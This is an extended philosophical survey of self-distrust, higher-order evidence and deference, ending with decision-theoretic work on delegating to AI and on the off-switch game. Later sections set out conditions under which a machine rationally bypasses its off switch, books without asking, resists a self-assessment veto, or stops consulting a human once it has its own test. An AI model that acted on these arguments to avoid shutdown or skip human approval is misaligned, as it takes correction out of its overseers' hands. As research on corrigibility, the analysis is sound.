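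Sorensen called this a low account of rationality. He argued that caution must stop being rational at some point, and that a person has surely reached that point when she sees that a claim follows in one step from her beliefs. He also thought that an ideally attentive thinker who grasped both premises together would automatically believe the conclusion. Reed Richter took a position closer to Conee's, on which someone may accept a generalisation without accepting one of its obvious instances.

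Sorensen himself thought she should refuse to believe that the device works on her, however good the evidence. He compared the claim that she is an anti-expert to "I have no evidence about anything", which no evidence could make it rational to believe. Some other explanation, such as a fault in the trials, would always be more reasonable. He did allow her to become somewhat more confident that she is an anti-expert, as long as she does not come to believe it.

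That is easier to accept after a dozen trials than after a great many. Richter imagined testing the device on 999 exact clones of the person. It would be strange for her to expect it to fail on her only because she is the thousandth copy.

Raleigh offers a case in which there is no experiment to doubt. Selma considers making the judgment "I am not in this total mental state", which includes all her beliefs, desires and experiences at that moment. Let M* be the state she would be in if she added this belief and changed nothing else. If she forms the belief, "this total mental state" refers to M*, which she is then in, so the belief is false. If she does not form it, she is not in M*, so what she would have believed is true. She can work all this out by reflection. She can't avoid the problem by changing her mind about something else first, because the same argument will then apply to a slightly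 different state.

Selma could deny that she is an anti-expert about this claim only by rejecting a simple piece of reasoning that she fully understands. Raleigh points out that Sorensen criticised Conee for recommending this. The case seems to refute the view that a rational person can always reject the evidence. But Selma's anti-expertise is very mild, since she knows of a truth that she is not in a position to believe, and missing it does her no harm.

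In *Cogito and Moore*, Barnett suggests how evidence could support a claim that a person should not accept. In an example adapted from Declan Smithies and Ralph Wedgwood, Stella has conclusive evidence that it will rain, stubbornly withholds belief, and can tell that she is withholding it. Her evidence supports the claim "It will rain, but I do not believe that it will". But if she judged the claim true, she would thereby believe that it will rain, which would make the claim false. Barnett argues that judging is a mental act, so the norms of practical reason apply to it. On this view, someone who aims to judge truly has a reason not to judge a claim true when doing so would make it false. If this is right, the neurologist's evidence may be as good as it looks, and her problem is partly about what to do.

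### When believing it might help

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people are sometimes more rational for believing that they are anti-experts. Christensen builds an example on Bommarito's idea of irrationality that a person cannot overcome. A trustworthy psychologist tells you that you underestimate the competence of people with certain accents. She adds that you will fail if you try to compensate, and that you will not be able to stop forming opinions about these people. So you cannot follow the advice to correct your beliefs or the advice to suspend them. Christensen thinks it is far from obvious that believing the psychologist would be irrational, even though it would make you incoherent.

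Christensen distinguishes two senses in which believing that you are an anti-expert might be irrational. It might guarantee that you fall short of some ideal of rationality, such as coherence, or it might be a worse response than another one open to you. For people who know their own minds, Sorensen's proof and Egan and Elga's bounds establish the first kind of irrationality but not the second, because the alternatives may also fall short of an ideal. For example, a person who dismisses the psychologist's evidence stays coherent by ignoring something she has good reason to believe. On this view, Conee and Sorensen must each sacrifice some ideal, and they disagree about which.

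This is probably the best description of how people with stubborn biases should think about themselves. An employer who accepts the psychologist's report has an excellent reason to let someone else assess the applicants. He would expect his judgment to be mistaken and defer for that reason. But unless he was quite unsure what he thought of the applicants, this expectation would be incoherent, so he would not satisfy the first condition for self-distrust.

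### Choices and facts

The man in Damascus can be 99 per cent sure that he will choose the wrong city without any of these difficulties. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to go to Aleppo and to stay. Then he gives a probability of 0.495 to going and finding Death in Aleppo, and 0.495 to staying and finding Death in Damascus, for a total of 0.99. He also thinks it 50 per cent likely that Death is in Aleppo. These probabilities are consistent because his choice is evidence about where Death is. His probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.99 given that he goes there and 0.01 given that he stays.

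The doctor has no such pair of suppositions to consider, because whether the patient has the disease does not depend on what the doctor thinks, and the doctor already knows what she thinks. Once she has accounted for how she reached her opinion, she has a single probability for the disease. The probability that her diagnosis is wrong is one minus the probability that it is right, so it cannot be above 1/2 while she still favours that diagnosis.

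Before she reaches a diagnosis, her position is more like the man's. If her record is bad enough, she can be 90 per cent sure that whatever she first writes down will be wrong, since she does not yet know what it will be. But once she has written down "embolism" and taken her record into account, she will think an embolism only 10 per cent likely. The note on the chart may still read "embolism", but it no longer expresses her judgment. The man's choice, by contrast, can remain his choice after he learns that it is probably wrong, since he can ride into Aleppo while 99 per cent sure that Death is there.

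Raleigh mentions two further differences between Death in Damascus and the usual cases of anti-expertise. People can't decide what to believe the way they can decide where to go. And someone who is unsure what to believe can suspend judgment, whereas the man has to be in one city or the other.

Sorensen thinks the limit applies even to choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article uses a case from Skyrms, in which a psychologist predicts with 90 per cent accuracy whether you will choose a red or a blue box, then puts $1 in the box he expects you to choose and $10 in the other. Sorensen argues that nobody can rationally choose an option she believes is inferior, so if you do choose, you cannot really believe you are choosing as an anti-expert.

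This seems to confuse the belief that one will choose the worse option with the belief that a particular option is worse. As in Damascus, a causal agent who ranks the boxes equally can be 90 per cent sure that she will pick the one containing $1 without believing that either box is inferior. An evidential agent can even believe that the other box probably holds more money, because she does not rank the boxes by that belief.

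Egan and Elga's navigator has both problems. When he suspends judgment about which way to turn, he considers left and right equally likely to be correct, and he has no reason to think those probabilities are wrong. But he still has to turn. If his bad record extends to turns he takes without conviction, he can be confident that he is about to go the wrong way, even though he has no false belief about which turn is correct.

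## What should an agent do with evidence that its reasoning is defective?

A doctor who learns that she has been awake for 36 hours cannot coherently keep her diagnosis while thinking it is probably wrong. She still has to decide whether to lower her confidence, go over the case again, ask a colleague, or carry on as before.

The symptoms and test results are first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether the patient has an embolism. The nurse's remark about sleep is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether the doctor reasoned soundly. Christensen points out that the force of such evidence depends on whose reasoning it concerns. A rested colleague who had reached the same diagnosis from the same chart could hear the remark and stay just as confident.

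In Christensen's clearest example, you are told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and you conclude that Ferdinand is not a bull. You then learn that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get logic puzzles like this one wrong while feeling normal. Your answer still follows from the premises, but it would be rash to bet heavily on it. Christensen concludes that you must to some extent "bracket" your original reasons, that is, set them aside even though they may be perfectly good.

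### Must the belief yield?

Suppose the doctor read the tests correctly and they strongly support a diagnosis of embolism. The warning about sleep is then misleading, though she cannot know that. If she keeps her diagnosis while accepting that she is probably not justified in believing it, philosophers call her state epistemic akrasia. They disagree about whether this state can be rational and, if it cannot, which of the two attitudes she should give up.

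On defeat views, which Christensen favours, the doctor should give up the diagnosis or hold it less firmly. Otherwise she could reason that the patient has an embolism, that she diagnosed an embolism, and that lack of sleep has therefore not affected her judgment. She could do the same for every patient on the ward and end up with an apparently perfect record. This kind of argument, called bootstrapping, would let people dismiss any warning about their reasoning by appealing to the conclusion that the warning calls into question.

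Bracketing is hard to reconcile with other rules of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, by Sophie Horowitz, sets out an argument from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who rejects defeat views. Rationality plausibly requires people to believe what their evidence entails. The premises about Ferdinand still entail your answer after you hear about the drug, so following a defeat view means breaking a requirement that still applies. Adding an exception for drugged people only postpones the problem, because someone could have reason to doubt that she is applying the exception correctly.

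Defeat views also conflict with the usual way of updating beliefs. Before her shift, the doctor can estimate how likely an embolism would be given certain test results. Her estimate will not depend on how tired she will be, since her tiredness does not affect whether the patient has one. Schoenfield (2025) notes in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* that ignoring the warning is therefore the policy that, by her earlier probabilities, makes her later beliefs most accurate. But this assumes that she can carry out the policy, and a tired doctor who tries to believe what the tests support may end up believing something else.

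### Must the self-criticism yield?

On the right-reason view, the doctor should keep her diagnosis and reject the criticism of it. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum (2015) defends the thesis that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". He starts from the premise that akrasia is irrational. Suppose the tests rationally require the doctor to believe that the patient has an embolism. If she could also rationally believe that the tests do not justify this diagnosis, she could be akratic without being irrational. So she cannot rationally believe that they do not justify it, even if she has good evidence that she is exhausted.

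Titelbaum limits the thesis to truths that a person could know without relying on experience. The doctor could rationally be wrong about what a smudged lab report says, but not about what those results would support. It may seem strange for rationality to dictate opinions on particular claims, but Titelbaum replies that standard probability theory already requires certainty about logical truths, and that dropping this requirement creates other problems. For example, someone who could doubt that "all humans are mortal" implies "Socrates is mortal" could be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is.

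*It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017), a reply to Titelbaum, starts from the platitude that a belief on any subject can be rational but mistaken. It notes that this platitude leads to inconsistent requirements if akrasia is always irrational and the requirements of rationality apply to everyone. Titelbaum's critics therefore also have to reject one of these three claims or accept that the requirements of rationality are inconsistent.

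The practical objection seems more serious to me. A doctor who had misread the tests would be just as convinced that she should stand firm as one who had read them correctly. Titelbaum presents the thesis as a way of evaluating people's attitudes, which need not yield advice. It may be right as an evaluation, but the doctor cannot use it to find out whether she has made a mistake.

### Can both stand?

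On level-splitting views, the doctor may keep both attitudes. The tests justify her belief about the patient, and the news about sleep justifies her doubt about her reasoning. Defenders argue that a rule requiring her to follow the tests still applies when she has evidence that she failed to follow it.

An example from Timothy Williamson supports the idea that such a mismatch can be rational. Chloe glances at a clock with no markings, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. It points to minute 20, but she cannot see this exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that she should be 50 per cent sure of whichever minute it really points to and 25 per cent sure of each neighbouring minute. She is then 50 per cent sure of minute 20. But she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the hand is at 19 or 21, in which case she should be only 25 per cent sure of 20. The confidence she expects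 to be rational is therefore

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 37.5%

Chloe is coherent in thinking that her confidence may be too high but cannot be too low. She still has no reason to reduce it, because lower confidence would be right only if the hand pointed elsewhere, and she has already allowed for that possibility. Some philosophers reject the example because they deny that a rational person can be unsure what her evidence supports.

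Even if Chloe is rational, the doctor's position is different, because test results are normally a good guide to what is wrong with a patient. If the doctor believes the patient has an embolism but thinks the tests do not support that diagnosis, she must think she reached the truth by luck. If she thinks tiredness made her misjudge the tests, she must even think it lucky that she had not slept. Horowitz argued in 2014 that if this reasoning is permissible, so is bootstrapping. These consequences make level-splitting hard to accept as advice, though it may still correctly describe what each body of evidence supports.

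### How far should confidence fall?

A defeat view needs to specify how much confidence the doctor should lose. One answer is calibration, the rule of matching your confidence in a conclusion to your expected reliability, judged independently of the reasoning in question. Suppose the doctor thinks that doctors this tired get such diagnoses right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time, and that the two rates are equally likely. Her expected reliability is 70 per cent, so she should be 70 per cent sure of an embolism, however compelling her reasoning still seems.

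The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on self-doubt illustrates a drawback of the simple rule. Anton and Ana have the same evidence, but Anton correctly concludes that a claim is true, while Ana wrongly concludes that it is false. Both learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. Under the rule, each should be 60 per cent sure of their own conclusion, and both count as equally rational, though only Anton reasoned well.

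Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz propose instead that both should be 60 per cent sure of the conclusion the evidence actually favours. Roush objects that Ana cannot follow this advice, because she does not know that she misjudged the evidence.

Calibration also has to take account of what a person believed before she started reasoning. Schoenfield considers treating one's own reasoning as an instrument, like a thermometer. Let p be the probability you gave a claim beforehand and r the probability that your reasoning gives the right answer, whether or not the claim is true. If you conclude that the claim is true, your new probability should be

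p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

Schoenfield applies this to a pilot who works out whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She then learns that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the sufferer noticing. Schoenfield sets r at 0.5, and the table also gives figures for 0.6.

| Probability of enough fuel beforehand | Reliability of her reasoning | If she concludes "enough" | If she concludes "not enough" |
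|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

In the last row, a pilot whose calculation comes out as "not enough" should still think it 73 per cent likely that she has enough. She can coherently say that her calculation is probably wrong, because her considered judgment is now the 73 per cent estimate.

Schoenfield finds that this approach fails when the pilot doubts which conclusion her gauges make rational. On the instrument model, the gauges alone leave her 50 per cent confident, and her confidence changes only when she learns what she concluded from them. But then the gauges alone support neither answer, and she would be wrong to conclude that they did. Schoenfield tentatively suggests instead that the pilot uses her reasoning to find out what she would think on careful reflection. She normally trusts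 that opinion, but not when she may be short of oxygen.

Roush's version of calibration uses a person's reliability at each level of confidence, so it can raise confidence as well as lower it. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time when she feels 60 per cent sure should raise her confidence to 80 per cent. Roush shows that a person can coherently hold a confidence that she thinks doesn't match her reliability, provided she is at least slightly unsure what her confidence is. But she cannot rationally keep that confidence, because she would be ignoring what she takes to be the objective probability that she is right.

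### Yielding as a policy

Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the doctor's belief may remain justified, but she has an argument for criticising a doctor who keeps it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) treats this argument as the best defence of a rule that the belief should yield.

Lasonen-Aarnio evaluates a person's disposition by comparing how often it leads to success with how often the available alternatives would. A doctor who ignores a credible warning displays a disposition to keep her conclusions regardless of such warnings. If most warnings are accurate, she would do better with a disposition to yield to them. Yielding only to the accurate ones would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio holds that such dispositions "are not normally humanly feasible". She gives the example of climbers checking their equipment, who would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed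 to notice in order to check only when they had made one.

This argument does not depend on which of the three positions is right, but it does depend on how well the agent can tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. Agolli notes that even an imperfect ability to do this could make yielding every time the worse policy.

### Could an AI agent tell?

Agolli argues that some AI agents might have this ability. In the main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but does not identify an error. The warning is misleading, but the part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts it. The agent still believes its conclusion.

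A designer could add a veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Agolli objects that the process that keeps or drops conclusions may use information that the self-assessment cannot. In a study Agolli cites, Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's internal states to detect its wrong answers. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence predicts whether it will abandon an answer when given contrary advice.

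Agolli then imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a defective one loses a point, and dropping either scores zero. An internal signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
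|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is right by a wide margin when the agent lacks the signal, but an agent that has it does better by sometimes resisting. The signal has to be very accurate because sound cases are so rare. If it appeared in 15 per cent of the defective cases instead of 5, following it would score 95 − 135 = −40, and the agent should never resist.

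Agolli next gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the inference. It now classifies 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. But it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are sound, so it is wrong in most of the cases where a veto would make a difference. A veto would remove the 57 sound conclusions along with 44 defective ones, and the score would fall from 50 to 37.

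The agent's criticism is still useful. Only one of the 39 kept conclusions that it approves is defective. Suppose that reporting a conclusion scores the same as keeping it, and that each check deducts 0.2 points and prevents a defective conclusion from being reported. Checking the 101 disputed conclusions before reporting them raises their total score from 13 to 36.8, while checking the 39 approved ones would lower theirs from 37 to 30.2. So the agent does best to keep all 140 and check only those it has criticised.

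Agolli calls the resulting principle Comparative Authority. When an agent's self-assessment rejects a conclusion, the agent has reason to scrutinize that conclusion, but not automatically to withdraw it. Designers should let the self-assessment force withdrawal only if they have evidence that this helps the agent separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

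When an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. In another of Agolli's cases, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly judges this reasoning defective, so in this case it should drop the conclusion. Rewarding an agent when its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not reliably help, because it could learn to approve whatever it had concluded.

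The arithmetic is correct, but Agolli chose the figures to show what is possible. The studies of language models measure whether answers are correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Nobody has shown that such a signal guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. Agolli proposes testing this with investigations of known quality, including true conclusions reached by bad reasoning. Researchers would alter the signal to see whether the agent changes what it keeps without changing its self-assessment, then alter the evaluator's record to see whether the reverse happens.

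A positive result would matter more to designers than to the agent as it deliberates. If an agent cannot consult the signal and has no record of how well it has done by resisting such warnings, it has no good reason to think it should resist this one. Designers can compile that record by comparing the agent's past decisions with the facts. Giving the agent this record would not be bootstrapping, because the evidence would not come from the disputed conclusions.

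### Acting on doubt

In Agolli's example, when the check on the agent's inference is unfavourable, its self-assessment gives the conclusion about a 6 per cent chance of being sound, and all the unsound conclusions are false. If one mind holds both the conclusion and this assessment, it believes something that it considers about 94 per cent likely to be false, which is incoherent. If two separate processes produce them, one process distrusts the other. Either way, the doubt lasts only because the self-assessment lacks the agent's signal. With the signal, it would put the chance that a disputed conclusion is sound at about 56 per cent.

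A level-splitting doctor, by contrast, thinks the tests probably fail to support her diagnosis but still expects it to be true.

The doctor who calibrates is 70 per cent sure of the embolism and stands by that figure, but she may still have good reason not to act on the diagnosis yet. Suppose treating the wrong condition would mean a loss of 100 points, and a second scan would settle the matter with a loss of 5 points for the delay. Treating now has an expected loss of 30 points, so she should order the scan. She could also hand the case to a rested colleague whom she considers more reliable. Although she thinks she is probably right, a 30 per cent chance of error is high enough to justify either step.

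## When does a coherent agent defer to someone else?

The sleepless doctor hands her case to a rested colleague because she expects him to judge it better. Philosophers have worked out what a coherent agent must believe about another person before letting that person think or choose for it. Computer scientists have used similar reasoning to design machines that let people switch them off.

### Treating someone as an expert

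If we replace a person's later probabilities with someone else's, van Fraassen's Reflection principle becomes an account of expertise:

P(q | the expert's probability for q is x) = x

Suppose the doctor treats her colleague this way. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that he will be 95 per cent sure of an embolism, and a one-third chance that he will be 20 per cent sure. Her own probability should then be the weighted average, 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 20% = 70%, which it already is. She expects to revise it when he speaks, but the possible rise and fall cancel out on average, so she has no reason to change it now.

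The wrong treatment again loses 100 points, so her expected loss is 30 if she treats for an embolism on her own judgment. If her colleague decides, he will treat for an embolism when he is 95 per cent sure of one, with an expected loss of 5, and for the alternative when he is only 20 per cent sure of an embolism, with an expected loss of 20. Weighted by the probability of each case, the average is 10. She should therefore let him decide, even though she thinks her diagnosis is probably right. Once he has given his opinion, she will share his probability, so she will have no considered judgment that differs from his and might be mistaken.

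### Experts who doubt themselves

This principle fails when the expert is not certain that she deserves the deference. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest in *Deference Done Better*. Imagine you want to defer to whichever of two geologists is better informed, and one of them is 80 per cent sure that she is. Conditional on her being better informed, you must be certain that she is. But the principle tells you to adopt all her opinions, including her 80 per cent confidence that she is better informed.

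A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their example, either a or b is true, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of 0.2. If she learned that her opinion was the expert one, she could work out which was true, so someone evenly divided between a and b can satisfy the repaired principle. Yet nobody should let this expert bet for them, because she will always bet on the wrong possibility.

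They add that the evenly divided person cannot take the same view of her own fixed and known probabilities: "it can't think that it's bound to take the wrong bet". By those probabilities, a bet on a and a bet on b are equally good.

### Handing over every decision

Dorst and colleagues propose to define deference by decisions. You defer to an expert who shares your aims if, whatever the decision, you think letting her choose by her own probabilities is at least as good as any option you could pick yourself. They prove that you meet this condition exactly when you totally trust her, which means that for every quantity X and every number t,

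E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

E(X) is your own estimate of X, the average of its possible values weighted by your probabilities. If you learned that a surveyor you totally trust expects a house to sell for at least £300,000, you would expect at least that much too, but you need not adopt her exact figure.

For one half of the proof, suppose total trust fails, so that for some X and t, learning that the expert's estimate of X was at least t would leave yours below t. Someone could then offer a choice between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. The expert would take X exactly when her estimate was at least t, and in those cases you think the fixed sum is better. So you would rather take the sum yourself than let her choose.

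A person can trust an expert about every yes-or-no claim, and about how likely one claim is given another, yet still not want to defer to her about a bet. Dorst and colleagues found an example with three possibilities, in which a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which one is true. The expert would accept the bet whichever of her possible opinions she turned out to hold, but the person values it at −0.26 and would rather refuse it.

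Someone who has total trust in an expert can also still improve on the expert's judgement. In *local trust*, a forecaster called Alice is slightly overconfident when she gives a 75 per cent chance of rain, so on hearing that figure you would become 70 per cent sure. You would still rather let her bet for you than bet without hearing her forecast, but it would be better still to hear it and then choose the bet yourself. On this account, letting an expert decide is often second best to learning her opinion and making the decision yourself.

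### A delegate with different aims

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to the decision whether to delegate to AI systems. In its simplest example, a person thinks two states, a and b, are equally likely. She can bet on either, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so each bet is worth 0 to her. A delegate shares her aims and has the following opinions.

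| Actual state | Delegate's probability for a | Delegate's value for a bet on a | Delegate's value for a bet on b | Result of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| b | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The delegate is never certain, but it bets correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 1. The person can see this without thinking that her even probabilities were a mistake, since they were right given her evidence.

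A delegate's advantage in information can disappear if its aims are different. In another of their examples, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob can first look in a second box, which lets him rule out one of the two values that hers does not contain. If he shared her aims, leaving the choice to him would be worth about 2.33. But Bob gets either 4 more than Alice or 3 less from opening the box, with equal probability. Leaving the choice to him is then worth about 1.92, so Alice should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues use a scoring rule and omit two of Bob's gains when they add up his score, but the verdict is the same.)

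They then prove how much a person must agree with a delegate before she can hand over every decision. Suppose she learned exactly what the delegate believed and wanted. If she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the delegate must strictly prefer it too. And if the delegate thinks one event more likely than another, she must then think the first at least as likely as the second.

The proof assumes that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and aims, that it might choose either way when it is indifferent, and that the available acts include some with guaranteed outcomes and any mixture of the form "do this if the event happens, and that otherwise". If a person would disagree with a delegate of some particular outlook about two acts, there is a pair of mixed acts that differ only when the delegate has that outlook. The delegate would then choose the act she considers worse, and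 she would gain nothing in the other cases to make up for it, because there the two acts are the same. So a person willing to delegate every choice must expect to agree with her delegate once she knows its outlook.

An agent who delegates a narrower range of decisions needs to agree less with her delegate. Suppose she is 50 per cent sure of rain and will have the chance to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The delegate is either 60 or 40 per cent sure, and she considers it so underconfident that she would be certain of rain if she learned it was at 60, and certain of no rain if she learned it was at 40. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the delegate choose. But if the price is 90 cents, the delegate will refuse the ticket even when it is at 60, although she would want to buy if she knew it was at 60. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a delegate may have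 options that she lacks. Even a delegate that wanted to harm her would be worth using if its worst option was better for her than her own best option.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reverses the roles, so that a machine decides whether to defer to a human. The machine wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure how much its plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

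Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows what the plan is worth and stops it only when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 comes from the cases where she prevents a loss of 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, however small either probability is. But the human's choice has to depend on the plan's value. If lightning were as likely to trip the off switch on a good plan as on a bad one, the machine would have no reason to leave the switch connected.

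Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, obtain a similar result for a machine that infers a person's preferences from her choices. They find that the machine leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

People make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

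0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the machine defers only if e is at most 0.4. If the human tosses a coin, waiting is worth 1, so the machine acts without her.

Waiting and acting have different results only when the human presses the switch, so the machine should wait only if, on learning that she had pressed it, it would expect the plan to do no good. If she errs 20 per cent of the time, the machine should respond to a press by putting the chance that the plan is good at only 27 per cent, so it agrees with her. If she errs 40 per cent of the time, it should put that chance at 50 per cent. If her error rate is above 40 per cent, it should think she has probably stopped a good plan.

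The more confident the machine is in its plan, the more reliable the human must be for the machine to defer. If the possible gains and losses are equal in size, a machine that thinks its plan is probably good will defer only if the human is no more likely to err than the plan is to be bad.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Highest error rate at which the machine defers |
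|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, waiting for a perfect human is only as good as acting, and waiting for anyone less reliable is worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any machine that is certain what its plan is worth. They model human error differently, assuming that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, but they find the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They accept that the machine should sometimes overrule people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

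*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. Designers cannot ensure deference by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that knows too little about what people want will not propose useful plans.

### When would a rational machine refuse?

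*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the original result depends on strong assumptions about the machine as well as the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare deference with receiving free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but he assumed an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by conditionalization.

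A machine might satisfy neither assumption. Under Buchak's theory of risk aversion, which Solomon used to defend taking the envelope, an agent sometimes prefers to avoid free evidence because it might be misleading. Agents without exact probabilities can have similar preferences. An agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly should also refuse to learn in some situations. Neth expects capable machines to have such doubts, since exact conditionalization is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. Good's theorem can also fail under both causal and evidential decision theory when acts are correlated with states, as they are in Death in Damascus.

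A machine that doubts its own updating distrusts itself in a way, but this could make it avoid people's opinions instead of deferring to them. As Neth notes, much depends on whether the human's choice takes effect automatically. If the machine hears her answer and then decides, it may misuse what it learns. But if her answer settles the matter, the machine has no updating to do, so this kind of self-doubt seems to give it no reason to keep the decision from her.

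Neth's other argument applies even to a machine that meets all of Good's assumptions. An AI assistant is considering whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers according to her true preferences, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But suppose that with probability ε her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, because the assistant mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking and obeying is then worth

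0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, the assistant should book without asking.

This is compatible with Good's theorem because an assistant that defers has to obey the answer, whereas one that only learns the answer can still ignore it. When ε is 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7. Listening and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because the assistant would book even if Alice said no.

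The threshold is so low partly because Alice has little to lose. Even if she never misleads the assistant, asking gains only half a point. In an example that is not Neth's, a plan has a 99 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −500. Acting is worth 4.9 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so the machine should defer even to a human who errs one time in three. A machine can be very confident in its plan and still have good reason to ask, if it recognises how bad the unlikely outcome would be.

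Neth's objection applies most strongly to that proviso. A machine might be confident that people would welcome a climate change fix that permanently turned the sky orange, and go ahead without asking. Designers gave the machine uncertain aims because they could not specify the right ones. But whether it defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, which Neth argues are presumably just as hard to specify.

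Deference is also less predictable when the machine has information the human lacks, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Even a perfectly rational human may stop a plan that the machine has good reason to think she would want, so the machine sometimes does best to avoid shutdown. Letting the two communicate never lowers the value they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the machine defer less.

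*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two machines that can each ask the same human for supervision. When the machines are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them becomes more inclined to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. The rule that a machine should defer less to a less reliable human therefore may not hold when several machines are involved.

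### Deferring without self-distrust

The machine in the off-switch game defers, at least when the human is reliable enough, so it meets the second of the three conditions for self-distrust. But it does not expect its considered judgment to be mistaken. It thinks its plan is probably good, with a probability of 0.6. Its considered judgment is that it should wait for the human, and it has no doubts about that.

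Under the total trust condition, a coherent agent can defer to someone else with little or no distrust of itself. An agent that is certain of its own probabilities totally trusts itself, for the same reason that it cannot be in a state of Refraction. It can also totally trust someone else, because it expects that person's opinions to reflect evidence it does not yet have.

Changing one part of the game at a time shows that the machine defers to get the benefit of the human's information. If a coin controls the switch instead of a human, the machine goes ahead even though its plan still has a 40 per cent chance of being bad, because a coin toss carries no information about the plan. If the human never errs, the machine waits even when the plan has only a 5 per cent chance of being bad. It is like the causal agent in Damascus, who hires the guide for her information, rather than the evidential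 agent, who pays for a coin toss.

The machine therefore defers only as long as the human's judgement can improve its decision. Suppose that she errs 20 per cent of the time, so that waiting for her is worth 4 and acting is worth 2. The machine then finds its own test, which errs only 10 per cent of the time and whose errors are unrelated to hers. After a favourable result, it gives the plan a 93 per cent chance of being good and goes ahead without asking her. After an unfavourable one, it puts the chance at 14 per cent and switches itself off, again without asking her.

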